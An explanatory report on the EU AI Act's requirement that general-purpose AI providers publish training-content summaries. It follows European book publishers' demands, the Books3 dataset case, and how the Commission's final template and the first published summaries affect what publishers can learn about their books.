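# The Federation of European Publishers and the EU template for AI training-data summaries

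## What does the AI Act require, and why do book publishers care?

European book publishers want to know which books AI companies have used to train their models. Since August 2025, the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, has required those companies to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. Publishers and the European Commission disagree about how much the summary must reveal, especially whether publishers should be able to tell from it that a company used a particular book.

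The Federation of European Publishers (FEP) represents publishers in Brussels. It was founded in 1967, and its members are 31 national associations of book, journal and educational publishers. Its president is the Polish publisher Sonia Draga, according to the federation's *About FEP*. FEP puts European book publishers' 2022 sales at about €23.9 billion, and they issued some 575,000 new titles that year.

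FEP mostly acts through coalitions of rightsholders, meaning anyone who owns copyright or a related right in a work. FEP and 39 other organisations signed IFPI's *Joint statement by a broad coalition of rightsholders* (2025), and the list of signatories is a fair guide to FEP's usual partners. The European Writers' Council, a federation of 53 writers' and translators' associations, represents authors. The European Newspaper Publishers' Association represents newspapers, and the European Magazine Media Association represents magazines. STM is the trade association for academic and professional publishers, and its members publish over 70% of all journal articles. IFPI represents record companies, GESAC the societies that manage composers' and writers' rights, and FIAPF film producers. A joint text has to suit record labels as well as publishers of novels, so it will be fairly general about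 "works". FEP's views on books in particular are easier to find in what it has written alone or with the rest of the book trade.

### Article 53 and its recitals

The duties fall on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, which is the company that puts the model on the EU market. Such models, which include large language models, can do many different tasks. The official text, the European Commission's *Article 53*, contains four of these duties. Under points (a) and (b), the provider must write technical documentation for the authorities and for companies that build products on the model. Publishers do not see this documentation, and the authorities must keep what they receive confidential.

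Point (c) obliges the provider to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting rightsholders' refusals to let others mine their works. Point (d) obliges it to "draw up and make publicly available" the summary of training content, on a template from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Providers of open-source models can be exempt from points (a) and (b), but not from (c) or (d). Providers whose models were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to publish the summary, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

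Point (d) is thus the only one of the four duties that requires providers to publish anything, and the Act does not define "sufficiently detailed" or "summary". Recital 107 comes closest to defining them. Recitals are the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law; courts use them to interpret the articles, but they create no duties. The Commission reprinted Recital 107 in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025).

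Under the recital, the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". An AI company will take this to mean that it must mention every kind of source but need not describe any in depth. Slaughter and May reads the recital in much the same way in *How to train your GPAI model*, saying that a provider does not have to specify each copyrighted work. A publisher can reply that book titles are not technical details, since any reader understands them, unlike how a company filtered its data or in what proportions it mixed them.

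The recital also calls for "due account" to be taken of trade secrets and confidential business information, which helps AI companies because they compete partly on their choice of data. But taking an interest into account is weaker than letting it decide the matter, and the same sentence gives the summary a purpose that favours more disclosure.

The summary is meant to help anyone with a legitimate interest, including copyright holders, to "exercise and enforce their rights". That phrase helps the publishers' case most, and the coalition of July 2025 quoted it, but left out the other interested parties and described rightsholders as the "primary beneficiaries". The recital gives copyright holders only as an example. The European Commission also regards researchers, consumers, people whose personal data went into a model and companies that build on the model as interested parties. The coalition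 was therefore right that enforcement is a stated aim of the summary, but wrong to imply that the drafters had only rightsholders in mind.

Finally, the recital gives an example of how to do this, "listing the main data collections or sets", such as large databases or archives, with a narrative explanation of other sources. This is the most concrete part of the recital, and it refers to datasets rather than individual works. The word "main" allows a provider to leave smaller datasets off the list and cover them in the narrative. Publishers can correctly point out that "for example" does not limit how much detail can be required, but anyone who had wanted a list of individual books would probably have chosen a different example.

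The companies have a somewhat stronger case on the wording alone, and the Commission later agreed with them that disclosure need not identify individual works. But the recital treats a list of datasets as a way to help people enforce their rights. The list helps only if rightsholders can look inside the datasets, which the recital does not address.

Under Recital 108 of the AI Act, the AI Office should monitor whether a provider has a copyright policy and has published a summary, but should not carry out "a work-by-work assessment of the training data". The Act does not change ordinary copyright enforcement, so if a company has unlawfully copied a novel, the publisher has to discover it and go to court.

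Both sides can use this text too. A company may argue that it shouldn't have to list individual titles if the regulator won't examine them individually. A publisher may answer that it needs the list because no official will check the titles. The publisher's argument seems better, since the recital limits what the AI Office does, not what a provider publishes. But the argument shows only that publishers need the information from somewhere, which doesn't mean the summary has to supply it.

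### The text and data mining exception

Training a model involves copying, and copying a book normally requires permission. In Europe, the main way around this requirement is an exception in the 2019 copyright directive for text and data mining (TDM), the automated analysis of large amounts of material. Article 4 of the directive, *Exception or limitation for text and data mining*, makes EU countries allow such copying on two conditions. The person copying must have lawful access to the work, and the rightsholder must not have expressly reserved the right, for instance by "machine-readable means" if the work is online. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Copyright Directive* notes that the exception also covers commercial mining. Reserving the right is usually called opting out, and the European Commission's *Recital 105* confirms that an AI company then needs the rightsholder's authorisation.

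Some people dispute that the exception covers AI training. In *Copyright enforcement in the artificial intelligence environment* (2026), the Danish politician Mogens Jensen proposed a draft resolution to the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, which is not an EU body, asking governments to clarify that the exception does not cover AI training. The drafters of the AI Act evidently thought it could, since they would otherwise have had no reason to mention opt-outs in Article 53.

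A publisher that has opted out for a novel has grounds to sue or to demand a licence fee if an AI company copied it anyway, but the publisher cannot tell from outside whether the company did. The source of the copy also matters. A company that took the book from a pirate site did not have lawful access, so the exception does not apply, whether or not the publisher opted out. A machine-readable notice on the publisher's own website has no effect on copies circulating elsewhere.

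Licensing has the same problem. A company that already has a copy has little reason to pay for one, and a publisher who cannot show that the copy exists is in a poor position to bargain. MLex's *EU's AI Office holds promise for right holders to enforce copyright rules* reported that rightsholders were delighted with the transparency duty but saw it as only a first step towards exercising their rights. FEP's 2026 press release, *Creative sectors need less good sentiments and more enforcement against generative AI*, went further and called transparency "a precondition for any licensing or enforcement". The word "any" is too strong, because publishers and authors have brought several cases without help from the AI Act. The best-known concern Books3, a collection whose contents became public more or less by accident.

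### Books3

Books3 is a file containing the full text of between 190,000 and 200,000 books. Shawn Presser, an independent developer, made it in 2020 to reproduce the training data of OpenAI's GPT-3, which included two undisclosed collections that OpenAI called Books1 and Books2. According to WIRED's *The Battle Over Books3 Could Change AI Forever* (2023), Presser took a week to find a site hosting the books of Bibliotik, a "shadow library" of pirated ebooks, and convert them to plain text.

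The research group EleutherAI then put Books3 into the Pile, a large public training set. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) openly states that the books came from a copy of Bibliotik, and explains that books are invaluable for teaching a model to handle long passages and tell coherent stories. Books3 made up about 101 of the Pile's 825 gibibytes.

Meta was equally open at first. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced Meta's first Llama models, listed Books3 among the training data. Books3 and a set of out-of-copyright books together made up 4.5% of the training mix, and this material was used about twice during training, while most of the rest was used only once. The largest Llama model did slightly worse than two Google models on a broad test of academic knowledge, and the Meta researchers wrote that this might be because they had used too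 few books and academic papers.

By February 2023 anyone could know that Meta had trained on Books3. Hardly anyone knew which books it contained, because the file had no titles or authors' names, just one long line of text per book. Alex Reisner, a writer and programmer, identified most of them that summer for The Atlantic's *Revealed* (2023). He downloaded the Pile, isolated Books3, wrote a program to extract the ISBN (the standard book number) from each entry, and looked the numbers up in an online book database. He could identify more than 170,000 of the roughly 190,000 entries. Over 30,000 came from Penguin Random House and its imprints, 14,000 from HarperCollins and 1,800 from Oxford University Press. They included books by Elena Ferrante and Zadie Smith, and 102 pulp novels by L. Ron Hubbard.

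Before Reisner's article appeared, the Rights Alliance, a small Danish anti-piracy group, had spent a week going through Books3. It found at least 150 works by authors it represented and got the main host to take the file down. In March 2025 the French publishers' association SNE and two authors' societies sued Meta in Paris. SNE said in *Authors and Publishers Unite in Lawsuit against Meta to Protect Copyright*, which FEP carried on its website, that it had found numerous works by its members in Meta's training datasets. Meta has acknowledged using Books3, some of which is in French, according to The Local's *French book rights owners take on Meta over AI* (2025); in a separate American case it argued that such training is "fair use", a doctrine of US law. Hogan Lovells' *SNE, SGDL and SNAC v Meta Platforms Inc* lists the Paris case as pending.

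This episode supports both sides of the argument about summaries. Meta had disclosed the name of a dataset, the kind of disclosure Recital 107 gives as an example, and the name was enough for publishers to trace their books and go to court. But it was enough only because anyone could download the dataset from the internet. If Books3 had been a private collection, SNE could not have learned from its name which books it contained.

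This openness did not last. The paper on Meta's next Llama model mentioned neither the Pile nor Books3, and lawyers told WIRED that the threat of lawsuits gives companies good reason not to disclose their sources. When it emerged that Meta had used Library Genesis, a much larger pirate library, for Llama 3, authors again had to rely on journalists. In *Meta pirated at least 101 of my books and articles*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus recounts finding his own work in Library Genesis with The Atlantic's search tool.

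### The book trade's statement of October 2023

Two months after Reisner's article, while EU lawmakers were still negotiating the AI Act, the book trade set out what it wanted from the law in a joint statement, *The EU must act now*. FEP, the European Writers' Council and the European and International Booksellers Federation issued it for the Frankfurt Book Fair. *Éditeurs européens exigent plus de transparence sur l'IA générative* (Nacer, 2023) suggests that the statement went online on Wednesday 18 October, and links it to the revelations about pirated books by Smith and Stephen King.

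The three federations accused AI developers of illegally using millions of books. They welcomed the European Parliament's proposal for a detailed summary of "the copyright-protected works used for training", but wanted the Commission and national governments to improve on it. The adopted Act instead requires a summary of "the content used for training". This wording is broader because it includes material that copyright doesn't protect, but it no longer mentions works, and a company can describe its content without naming any books.

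In the statement, the federations said that transparency should allow "a rightsholder to assess whether their work was used". They did not insist on a published list of titles, so a searchable database or a reliable answer to a publisher's enquiry might have satisfied them. They became more specific once the AI Office began work on the template.

The federations also maintained that such disclosure was "technologically simple" and would rely on data that developers "already collect and organise". They offered no evidence for this, and Books3 counts against it, because nobody had organised that collection by title. But one journalist identified about nine in ten of its books using a few home-made programs, and Meta could presumably have done at least as well. The federations' claim therefore looks reasonable for collections of whole books. It is much less convincing for text gathered from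 the web, where a chapter pasted into a blog post carries no ISBN. Web text supplied most of the first Llama model's training data.

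## What did the publishers and their allies ask for during the drafting?

FEP asked for a list of books before EU lawmakers had settled the text of the AI Act. When the European Parliament adopted its negotiating position on the Act in June 2023, FEP welcomed the vote in *Book publishers welcome the adoption of the AI Act*, but complained that a "detailed summary" would not let rightsholders protect their rights. Ricardo Levi, its president at the time, wanted AI companies to "grant access to the detailed list of books and articles they used for training" and to reveal where they had collected them. Granting access to a list need not mean publishing it. FEP's members adopted a position paper the same month, and FEP's summary of it, *FEP position paper on Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, is milder. It mentions "proportionate transparency obligations" and transparent training datasets, but not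 a list.

The final Act required only a summary, but FEP still welcomed it when the member states' ambassadors approved the text in February 2024. In the *FEP Statement on the COREPER adoption of the AI Act*, FEP called the transparency duty essential for publishers to enforce their rights and to make sure nobody had used their works illegally to train an AI. It no longer objected to a summary as such, presumably because the AI Office had yet to write the template and could still ask for a lot of detail.

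### The consultation and the French proposal

The AI Office consulted the public on general-purpose AI, including the template, from 30 July to 18 September 2024 and received over 430 responses. The European Writers' Council published its response as *EWC contribution to the AI Office consultation* (2024). It disputed the consultation's premise, arguing that the text and data mining exception does not apply to AI training. FEP does not appear to have published a response, so it is unclear what, if anything, it asked for at this stage.

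The European AI Office later summarised the responses in its slides, *Template for summary of training data* (2025). Under "Rightsholders/NGOs" it recorded a demand for "work-by-work disclosure of all sources of data". AI companies opposed naming specific works or web addresses, or revealing the exact proportions of their data. The slides do not identify which rightsholders wanted work-by-work disclosure, so it is unclear whether FEP was among them. But the AI Office clearly knew about the demand before it presented a draft.

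FEP's first joint text of this period was much vaguer. On 29 October 2024, FEP and 23 other organisations wrote to the Parliament, the incoming Commission and the member states. Their *Joint letter of creators and rightholders organisations* (2024) asked that the Act's transparency and copyright duties "be made meaningful", so that rightsholders could enforce their rights. It did not mention the template or propose a format for the summary. FEP's own note on the letter, *Cultural Creators Industries call on meaningful implementation of the AI Act*, also warned against making it easy for AI companies to get round the rules, but it proposed no format either.

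A far more detailed proposal came from France. The culture minister had asked the CSPLA, a council that advises the ministry on copyright, to work out what the summary should contain, and the government planned to use its answer in Brussels. Bensamoun, Ferreira and Pascal (2024), in *Report Task Force on the implementation of the European regulation*, argued that the Act does not rule out a list of the protected works used for training. FEP was one of many contributors, along with Google, Microsoft and the French AI company Mistral, but the three authors took sole responsibility for the report, so it can't be taken as FEP's position.

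Some AI companies had inferred from Recital 108 that a summary need not list individual works. Bensamoun and colleagues rejected this because the recital limits only the AI Office's checks.

They also distinguished between the ingredients, meaning the content a company collected, and the recipe, meaning what it did with that content, such as how it filtered the text. They argued that a company can list the ingredients publicly and keep the recipe secret. On this reading, the document counts as a summary because it leaves out the recipe, and it is "sufficiently detailed" if rightsholders can determine from it whether a company used their works. They did not think the length of such a document would be a problem, because companies that build models with billions of parameters can list billions of web addresses, and rightsholders are getting better at searching such lists.

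Their proposed template required more detail where the legal risk was higher. For works out of copyright or under a free licence, general information would be enough. A company with licensing deals would disclose that it had some, but not with whom. For everything else, a company would have to give the full web address and collection date of scraped material, and a link to each dataset. If a dataset had no link, they suggested that the company list its contents by whatever identifiers were available, such as ISBNs.

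The word "available" matters a great deal for books, because the paper accepted that a company cannot disclose names it does not have. A company with a private collection like Books3 could say that it had no identifiers to give, even if it could find most of them by looking. The paper also acknowledged that, because filtering would stay secret, the list might include works that were removed before training. A publisher would learn that a company had collected its novel, and the company could then try to prove that it had not trained on it.

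The French report makes a good case that the Act permits a list of works, but is less convincing that the Act requires one. The second claim depends on reading "summary" as an account that leaves out only the technical methods, and most people would not call a complete inventory of billions of items a summary. The report also points out that the EU's trade secrets directive leaves room for laws that force companies to disclose secrets in the public interest. This is true, but it is disputed whether the AI Act is such a law, and Recital 107 calls for trade secrets to be taken into account.

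### The preliminary template

On 17 January 2025, the AI Office presented its first outline, which had three parts, to a working group on the Code of Practice. Independent experts were drafting this voluntary code in parallel.

In the first part, a company would identify itself and the model, give the overall size of its training data, and tick boxes for the kinds of content, including "fictional texts, literature". The third part covered processing, including how the company respected opt-outs from text and data mining.

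The second part, a list of data sources, mattered most to publishers. A company would list the top 10% of the internet domains it had scraped, separately for text, images and other types of data. Small and medium-sized companies would list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever was lower, unless their model was powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. The AI Office did not explain in the slides how companies should rank the domains.

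Ready-made datasets had a different threshold. A company would name a publicly accessible dataset, or a private one acquired from a third party, only if it made up more than 5% of the data in its category. It would report just the number and combined size of the smaller datasets, and only the overall size of the data licensed from rightsholders.

A publisher could have learned from such a summary that a model had trained on fiction, and perhaps which large collections the fiction came from, but the company would not have had to name any individual novel. The AI Office nevertheless promised to "disclose the ingredients but not the secret recipe". Bensamoun and colleagues had used the same image a month earlier, but by ingredients they meant the works themselves, while the AI Office meant datasets and websites. Slaughter and May, advising business clients, found the outline broadly in line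 with expectations.

Participants had two weeks, until 31 January, to send comments, and the AI Office limited their answers to 500 words. The European Commission says that in the final version it took account of comments from 111 stakeholders, including AI companies, rightsholders' organisations, academics and public authorities.

### A test instead of a format

FEP and its partners sent a letter on 27 January, before the deadline, to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty. Kroet reported in the Euronews article *Generative AI code contradicts copyright law, industry says* that 15 organisations had signed, but the published list has 16. Most of the letter was about the Code of Practice, but the signatories also objected that the draft template would not give rightsholders enough information to assess whether AI companies had used their content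 for training.

This is nearly word for word the test that FEP had set with writers and booksellers in October 2023. The joint texts of 2025 never got much more specific, and none of them contains a request for titles or ISBNs. But a list of datasets or websites fails the test unless publishers can look inside them, so the coalition was in effect asking for detail about individual works. It left open whether that detail had to be public, as the October statement had.

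A general demand probably suited the coalition, because record companies, film producers and book publishers use different identifiers, and demanding a full list would have invited the obvious reply that the law requires only a "summary". But it gave the AI Office a standard to meet without suggesting how to meet it. FEP had been much clearer on its own in 2023.

Two months later the coalition had grown to 39 organisations, again including FEP. In its *Joint statement by a coalition of authors, performers and other rightsholders* (2025), issued on 28 March, the coalition attacked the third draft of the Code and said that having no Code would be better. Fortune (2025) reported that the draft's treatment of opt-outs was a big problem for the coalition. The statement's one paragraph on the template made two arguments.

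The first was that companies could disclose their training content "with little technical or financial effort". The signatories gave no figures, and the effort is hard to estimate because they had not said what form the disclosure should take. Like the similar claim of October 2023, this one is more plausible for collections of whole books than for scraped web pages.

The second was that companies must not misuse trade secret law to hide infringements. Few people would defend doing so, but this is a weak argument for disclosing a full list of works. Nobody outside the company can tell which entries are infringing until they have seen the list, which would also reveal everything the company had used lawfully, including choices that its competitors might want to copy. The argument is much stronger for disclosure on request. A publisher who asks about one novel and gets a truthful yes or no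 learns almost nothing about the rest of the collection. Bensamoun and colleagues had also distinguished confirming that a company used a work from revealing its overall method, and they thought the two sides could sign confidentiality agreements to protect anything more sensitive.

### The Creativity Works! letter

The most specific criticism of the draft came in the Creativity Works! letter *Creative & cultural sectors signal profound concerns* (2025). The coalition has 18 members, including FEP, the European and International Booksellers Federation, the Motion Picture Association and several football leagues. Its secretariat signed the letter on 12 May, and FEP did not sign in its own name. FEP presumably had no strong objection to the contents, but the wording can't be attributed to FEP itself.

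The coalition called the two thresholds, 10% of domains and 5% for datasets, arbitrary. That is fair, as the AI Office had given no reason for either number in its slides. But any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and what falls below it matters more. The coalition said smaller rightsholders would suffer most. This seems right for websites, because a small publisher's site is unlikely to make the top 10% if sites are ranked by size.

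The coalition also argued that companies could easily evade the thresholds by splitting their data. A dataset that made up 8% of a company's public data would have to appear in the summary, but if the company divided it into two halves of 4%, neither would. This is a good objection, because the outline contained no rule against splitting. The think tank Open Future, with the Mozilla Foundation, had already raised it in January in *Our feedback on the first outline for the AI training data template* (2025), giving the example of Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages that a company could divide by language or country. The two organisations asked for a list of all the datasets used, or at least much lower thresholds, but not for a list of works.

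Open Future also pointed out that text takes up far less space than video or images, so if a company measures all its datasets together, the text ones will tend to fall below the threshold. This point helps book publishers more than anything in the Creativity Works! letter. All of Books3 was roughly the size of a few dozen high-definition films. A collection can contain a large share of a country's literature and still look negligible next to a video dataset.

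Finally, Creativity Works! claimed that under such thresholds the use of Books3 "would have gone undetected". This is wrong about the past, because EleutherAI and Meta both named Books3 when no law required them to, and a legal minimum would not have stopped them. The claim makes more sense as a prediction, since companies may now disclose no more than the minimum, and a future dataset like Books3 could fall below the threshold.

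Whether it would do so depends on what the 5% is a share of. Creativity Works! described it as 5% of "training data", which sounds like all of the data. In the AI Office's slides it was 5% of the data in each category, so a public collection of books would have had to be large only compared with the company's other public datasets. That threshold is much easier to cross, especially for a company that gets most of its data by scraping the web itself. The coalition said it was relying on the information it had about the template, and it may have misread the slides.

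### Two publishers in the European Parliament

On 20 May 2025, two members of the European Parliament, Brando Benifei and Michael McNamara, hosted an evening for the creative industries. The speakers included Björn Ulvaeus of ABBA and two executives from book publishing companies. Publishers Weekly described the executives as members of FEP, although FEP's members are national associations.

Anne-Sylvie Bameule, the head of the French publisher Actes Sud, said that "fake AI transparency as currently proposed by the European Commission" would let AI companies go on stealing millions of books with impunity, as quoted in IFPI's *Creators and industry leaders rally for faithful implementation of AI regulation* (2025). A weak template does not make any copying legal, so "impunity" can only mean that publishers would not find out. This fear was reasonable for books taken from sources that the January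 outline would not have required companies to name.

Jesús Badenes del Río, head of the Spanish group Planeta's books division, called for "strong and full transparency requirements about all works used for generative AI models". Among 2025 statements by publishers close to FEP, this was the closest to the June 2023 demand. German creators had used almost the same words in an open letter to Virkkunen, which the Börsenverein, Germany's association of publishers and booksellers, announced that week had reached 10,000 signatures. But neither Badenes nor the German creators specified a public list. The British House of Lords had been more specific. On 12 May, Publishers Weekly noted, it backed an amendment that would require AI companies to specify which works they had used to train large language models. The House of Commons had yet to consider it.

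Throughout this period, the publishers were arguing about slides from January. The AI Office had planned to present the template itself at the end of February and have it adopted by the end of June. It showed developers and rightsholders a digest of their comments, according to MLex's *AI developers, right holders see feedback on EU template*. But around June, STM, the academic publishers' association, complained in an update, *EU AI Act's Code of Practice and summary of training content*, that the AI Office was talking to AI companies bilaterally and had not yet disclosed key elements of the template. The European Commission published the final version on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty took effect.

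## What does the final template tell a publisher about a book?

The final template does not require an AI company to name any book. How much a publisher can learn about one of its novels depends mostly on where the AI company got its copy.

Like the outline of January 2025, the template has three parts. In the first, a company identifies itself and its model and describes its training data as a whole. It gives the amount of text only as a range: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model processes. The company also describes the types of text it used. The European Commission suggests fiction as one type, but companies can choose their own categories. In the third part, a company explains how it respected opt-outs from text and data mining and how it kept illegal content out of its data.

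The second part covers the sources of the data, and this is where a publisher would look for traces of a novel.

### One novel, several routes

Suppose the company found the novel in a public dataset, meaning a collection that someone else compiled and anyone can download for free. If the dataset makes up more than 3% of the text in all the public datasets used for the model, the company must name it and, if possible, link to it. (The company does the same calculation separately for images, audio and video.) The publisher can then try to download the dataset and search it, as Reisner did with Books3. For smaller datasets, the company writes only a general description, which could mention that some of the content is under copyright.

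If the company licensed the novel, it has to disclose that it has licensing agreements and whether they cover text, images or other types of data, but it doesn't have to name the licensors. Companies can buy licences from collecting societies and content aggregators as well as from publishers, so a publisher might not know who has licensed its books.

The company may instead have obtained a private collection without a licence from the rightsholders, perhaps from a data broker. It has to name such a dataset only if the dataset is already publicly known, and can otherwise describe it in general terms. This is probably the worst rule for publishers. If a broker sold a company 100,000 pirated novels in a dataset that wasn't publicly known, their publishers would learn little more than that the company had obtained some copyrighted text, however large a share of the training data the novels made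 up.

If the company bought a paperback and scanned it, the scan belongs under "other sources", where the company writes a short narrative. "Printed books that we digitised" would probably be enough. The publisher would learn that the company scans books, but not which ones.

Novels can also reach a model less directly. A reader might upload one to a chatbot, and the company would then have to disclose only that it trains on users' conversations. Or the company might train its model on the output of another model that was trained on the novel. It would then name the other model, if that model is on the market, and link to its summary where there is one. If a chatbot only looks up the novel while answering a question, the company need not mention it in the summary.

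### What a domain name reveals

A company that collects web content with its own crawler, a program that gathers web pages automatically, must name the crawler, describe the kinds of websites it visited, and list the top 10% of domain names by how much content it took from each.

A company that has scraped one million domains therefore lists 100,000 of them. A small or medium-sized company lists the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower, so it would list 1,000 of the same million. The 1,000 limit applies to any such company that has scraped more than 20,000 domains.

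A typical book publisher's website consists mainly of covers, blurbs and short extracts. If it appeared on the list of domains, the publisher would learn only that the company had copied its marketing material. The full text of a novel is more likely to be on a pirate site. A large pirate library might well be in the top 10% of domains, and publishers would want to know if it was. But they couldn't tell from the domain name which books the company had copied from it, or whether those books remained in the training data after filtering. If the company had downloaded the library in bulk, the library might count as a public dataset and not appear on the list at all.

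For domains that a company leaves off the list, the European Commission recommends a voluntary "upon request" mechanism. A rightsholder could ask whether the company had scraped particular domains and used their content for training, and the company should answer in good faith. This resembles what the book trade wanted in October 2023, except that rightsholders would ask about websites rather than works. The mechanism also covers only content "that rightholders have made available on specific internet domains", which excludes pirate sites, and it doesn't extend to private datasets or scans. The Commission set no deadline for replying, and a company that ignores the request breaks no rule. The mechanism could be useful to a newspaper, whose articles are on its own website, but much less so to a novelist.

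### Would a company have had to name Books3?

Creativity Works! claimed in May 2025 that Books3 would have gone unnoticed under the thresholds in the January outline. Meta's paper on its first Llama models gives the dataset sizes needed to check this against both those thresholds and the final one. The test is only historical, because the duty to publish a summary came after those models.

Touvron and colleagues listed seven sources, which together took up about 4.75 terabytes. Books accounted for 85 gigabytes of this, or 1.8%. That figure included out-of-copyright books from Project Gutenberg, so Books3 was smaller still and would have fallen below both the final 3% threshold and the earlier 5% one. Meta would have had to name only three of its seven sources: the web archive Common Crawl, a cleaned-up version of Common Crawl called C4, and computer code from GitHub.

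This calculation assumes that all seven sources count as public datasets, that code counts as text, and that disk space is the right measure of size. The first two assumptions fit the template well, but the third is less certain. Books still come to about 2% if size is measured in tokens instead of bytes. But they made up 4.5% of the training mix, because Meta trained on them about twice.

On that measure, Books3 would probably have crossed the 3% line but not the 5% line. To cross the 3% line, it would have needed to supply two-thirds of the books portion. It likely did, because according to *Datasheet for the Pile* (2022), the full Books3 file was larger than all the books Meta kept after removing duplicates. However, the template defines a dataset's size as what remains after filtering, which is most naturally read as counting each book once.

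A publisher's chance of hearing about Books3 also depends on who crawled the web, and it is hard to see why it should. Common Crawl counts as a public dataset under the template. If Meta had collected the same pages with its own crawler, they would have belonged in another section, leaving only the other six sources, about 1.45 terabytes, as public data. Books would then have made up 5.9% of the public data, and Meta would almost certainly have had to name Books3 under the 3% rule.

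So Creativity Works! was right that a collection of this size could fall below the threshold, and lowering the threshold to 3% would not have changed the outcome for Meta. Newer models often use far more text, so a similar collection could be a smaller share today. It would exceed the threshold if a company trained on much less public data. Books3, for example, made up about 12% of the Pile.

Another complication is that Books3 may no longer count as public. *RedPajama* (2024), which describes an attempt to recreate Meta's training data, reports that the recreated dataset originally included Books3, which was removed because of copyright problems. The template doesn't settle how a company should classify an old copy of a dataset that has since disappeared. If the company treated it as private, the rule for publicly known datasets would apply, because Books3 is very well known. The company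 would then have to name Books3 if it was one of the "main" private datasets, but the template does not define "main".

### What changed after January

Slaughter and May's *Just in time! EU AI Office publishes template* notes that the final version largely kept the outline's structure, but the details changed quite a lot.

| | January 2025 outline | Final template |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Name those above 5% of the category | Name those above 3% for any one type of data; no splitting |
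| Private datasets, not licensed | Name those above 5% of the category | Name the main ones, if publicly known |
| Licensed data | Give the overall size for each type of data | Answer yes or no, and give the types of data |
| Scraped domains | Top 10% for each type of data | Top 10% by size, "in a representative manner" across types |
| Small companies' domains | Top 5% or 1,000, unless the model poses systemic risk | Top 5% or 1,000, with no exception |
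| Types of text | Tick boxes, including one for fiction | Free description |
| Amount of data | Overall size for each kind of source | Three broad ranges, for all sources together |

The AI Office clearly listened to some of the criticism. The final text rules out splitting datasets, which meets the objection from Creativity Works! and Open Future. Open Future had also worried that video files are so much larger than text, but this no longer matters for public datasets because companies compare text only with text.

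But publishers clearly gained only in the first row of the table. Their biggest loss is probably in the second. The January version would have required a company to name a large private dataset from a third party even if nobody outside had heard of it. Publishers also lost the sizes, so they can't check from a summary whether a company has applied the 3% rule correctly. The template still doesn't require the full list of datasets that Open Future had wanted, or do much for the smaller rightsholders Creativity Works! was worried about.

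The list of domains became vaguer too. In Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025), Zuzanna Warso objected that "in a representative manner across all modalities" could mean a single combined list, which might omit the sites that supplied most of one type of data. She also complained that companies could choose their own measure, such as file size, tokens or even the effect on a model's performance. The template rules out the last of these by requiring companies to rank domains by the size of the content, but it doesn't specify a unit. If a company ranks everything in bytes, sites full of video will push text sites down the list. Open Future had pointed out the same problem in a different section in January.

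### How companies have filled it in

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched in January 2026 for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI, and found none (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). They found only four from other developers. They also assessed a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 model, though they weren't sure Microsoft meant it as a summary.

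The researchers turned the template into 242 checks, gave more weight to the important ones, and marked each as sufficient, partly sufficient or insufficient. The checks covered transparency, such as whether the information was clear and complete, and usefulness, meaning whether readers could easily find and understand it. Apertus, a family of models from the Swiss AI Initiative, scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. The Phi-4 document scored 33% and 25%.

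Blankvoort and colleagues graded how well developers had completed the template, which requires little detail about some kinds of data. A publisher therefore may not be able to find its novel even in a summary with a good grade. Bria AI got an A for usefulness with a summary that described training only on licensed data, about which it had to disclose very little. Rightsholders took no part in the assessment, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation.

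In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), the same three researchers argued that if small teams could produce a summary, well-funded companies could too. This is convincing about effort, but the two best-known open projects in the sample, Apertus and Hugging Face's SmolLM, apparently had no web scraping of their own to report, so they did not have to list domains. A developer that relies on well-known public datasets also has less to hide from its competitors.

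The large companies began to publish around the time the AI Office gained the power to enforce the duty, on 2 August 2026. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that Blankvoort and Pandit's research group in Dublin had found 39 summaries by 7 August. No provider had named the specific websites it crawled. Most mentioned Common Crawl but not which version, and since the archive changes with each crawl, a rightsholder couldn't look up which pages the company had used. By early December the group's tracker, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries and 46 models that seemed to need one but had none.

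OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated 2 September, is a good example of what a publisher gets from a leading company. OpenAI reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, including "general web content, reference materials, technical documentation, source code, and other text". The summary doesn't mention books or fiction. Under the January outline, OpenAI would have had to decide whether to tick a box for fiction.

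Common Crawl is the only dataset that OpenAI names. The template offers "yes" and "no" as answers about licensing, but OpenAI added a third box, "Other", and wrote that it enters into broad partnerships that may include access to non-public content. It also used private datasets from third parties, which it describes only as covering "a diverse set of domains and contexts". The template requires only a general description, but this one falls short because it doesn't indicate the nature of the content, such as whether it is under copyright. Under "other sources", OpenAI mentions data that it and its vendors created, but no scanned books. A publisher might conclude that OpenAI hadn't scanned any books for this model, but couldn't rule out that a third party had scanned some and supplied them as a private dataset.

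The most useful information for book publishers concerns piracy. OpenAI states that it filtered out domains known for persistent copyright infringement, using a US government list of notorious pirate markets "as a signal". This should have kept out some of the best-known pirate libraries, if they were on the list. OpenAI does not address copies on obscure sites or on the "document-hosting and sharing services" it includes among its most relevant sources, where users can upload whole books.

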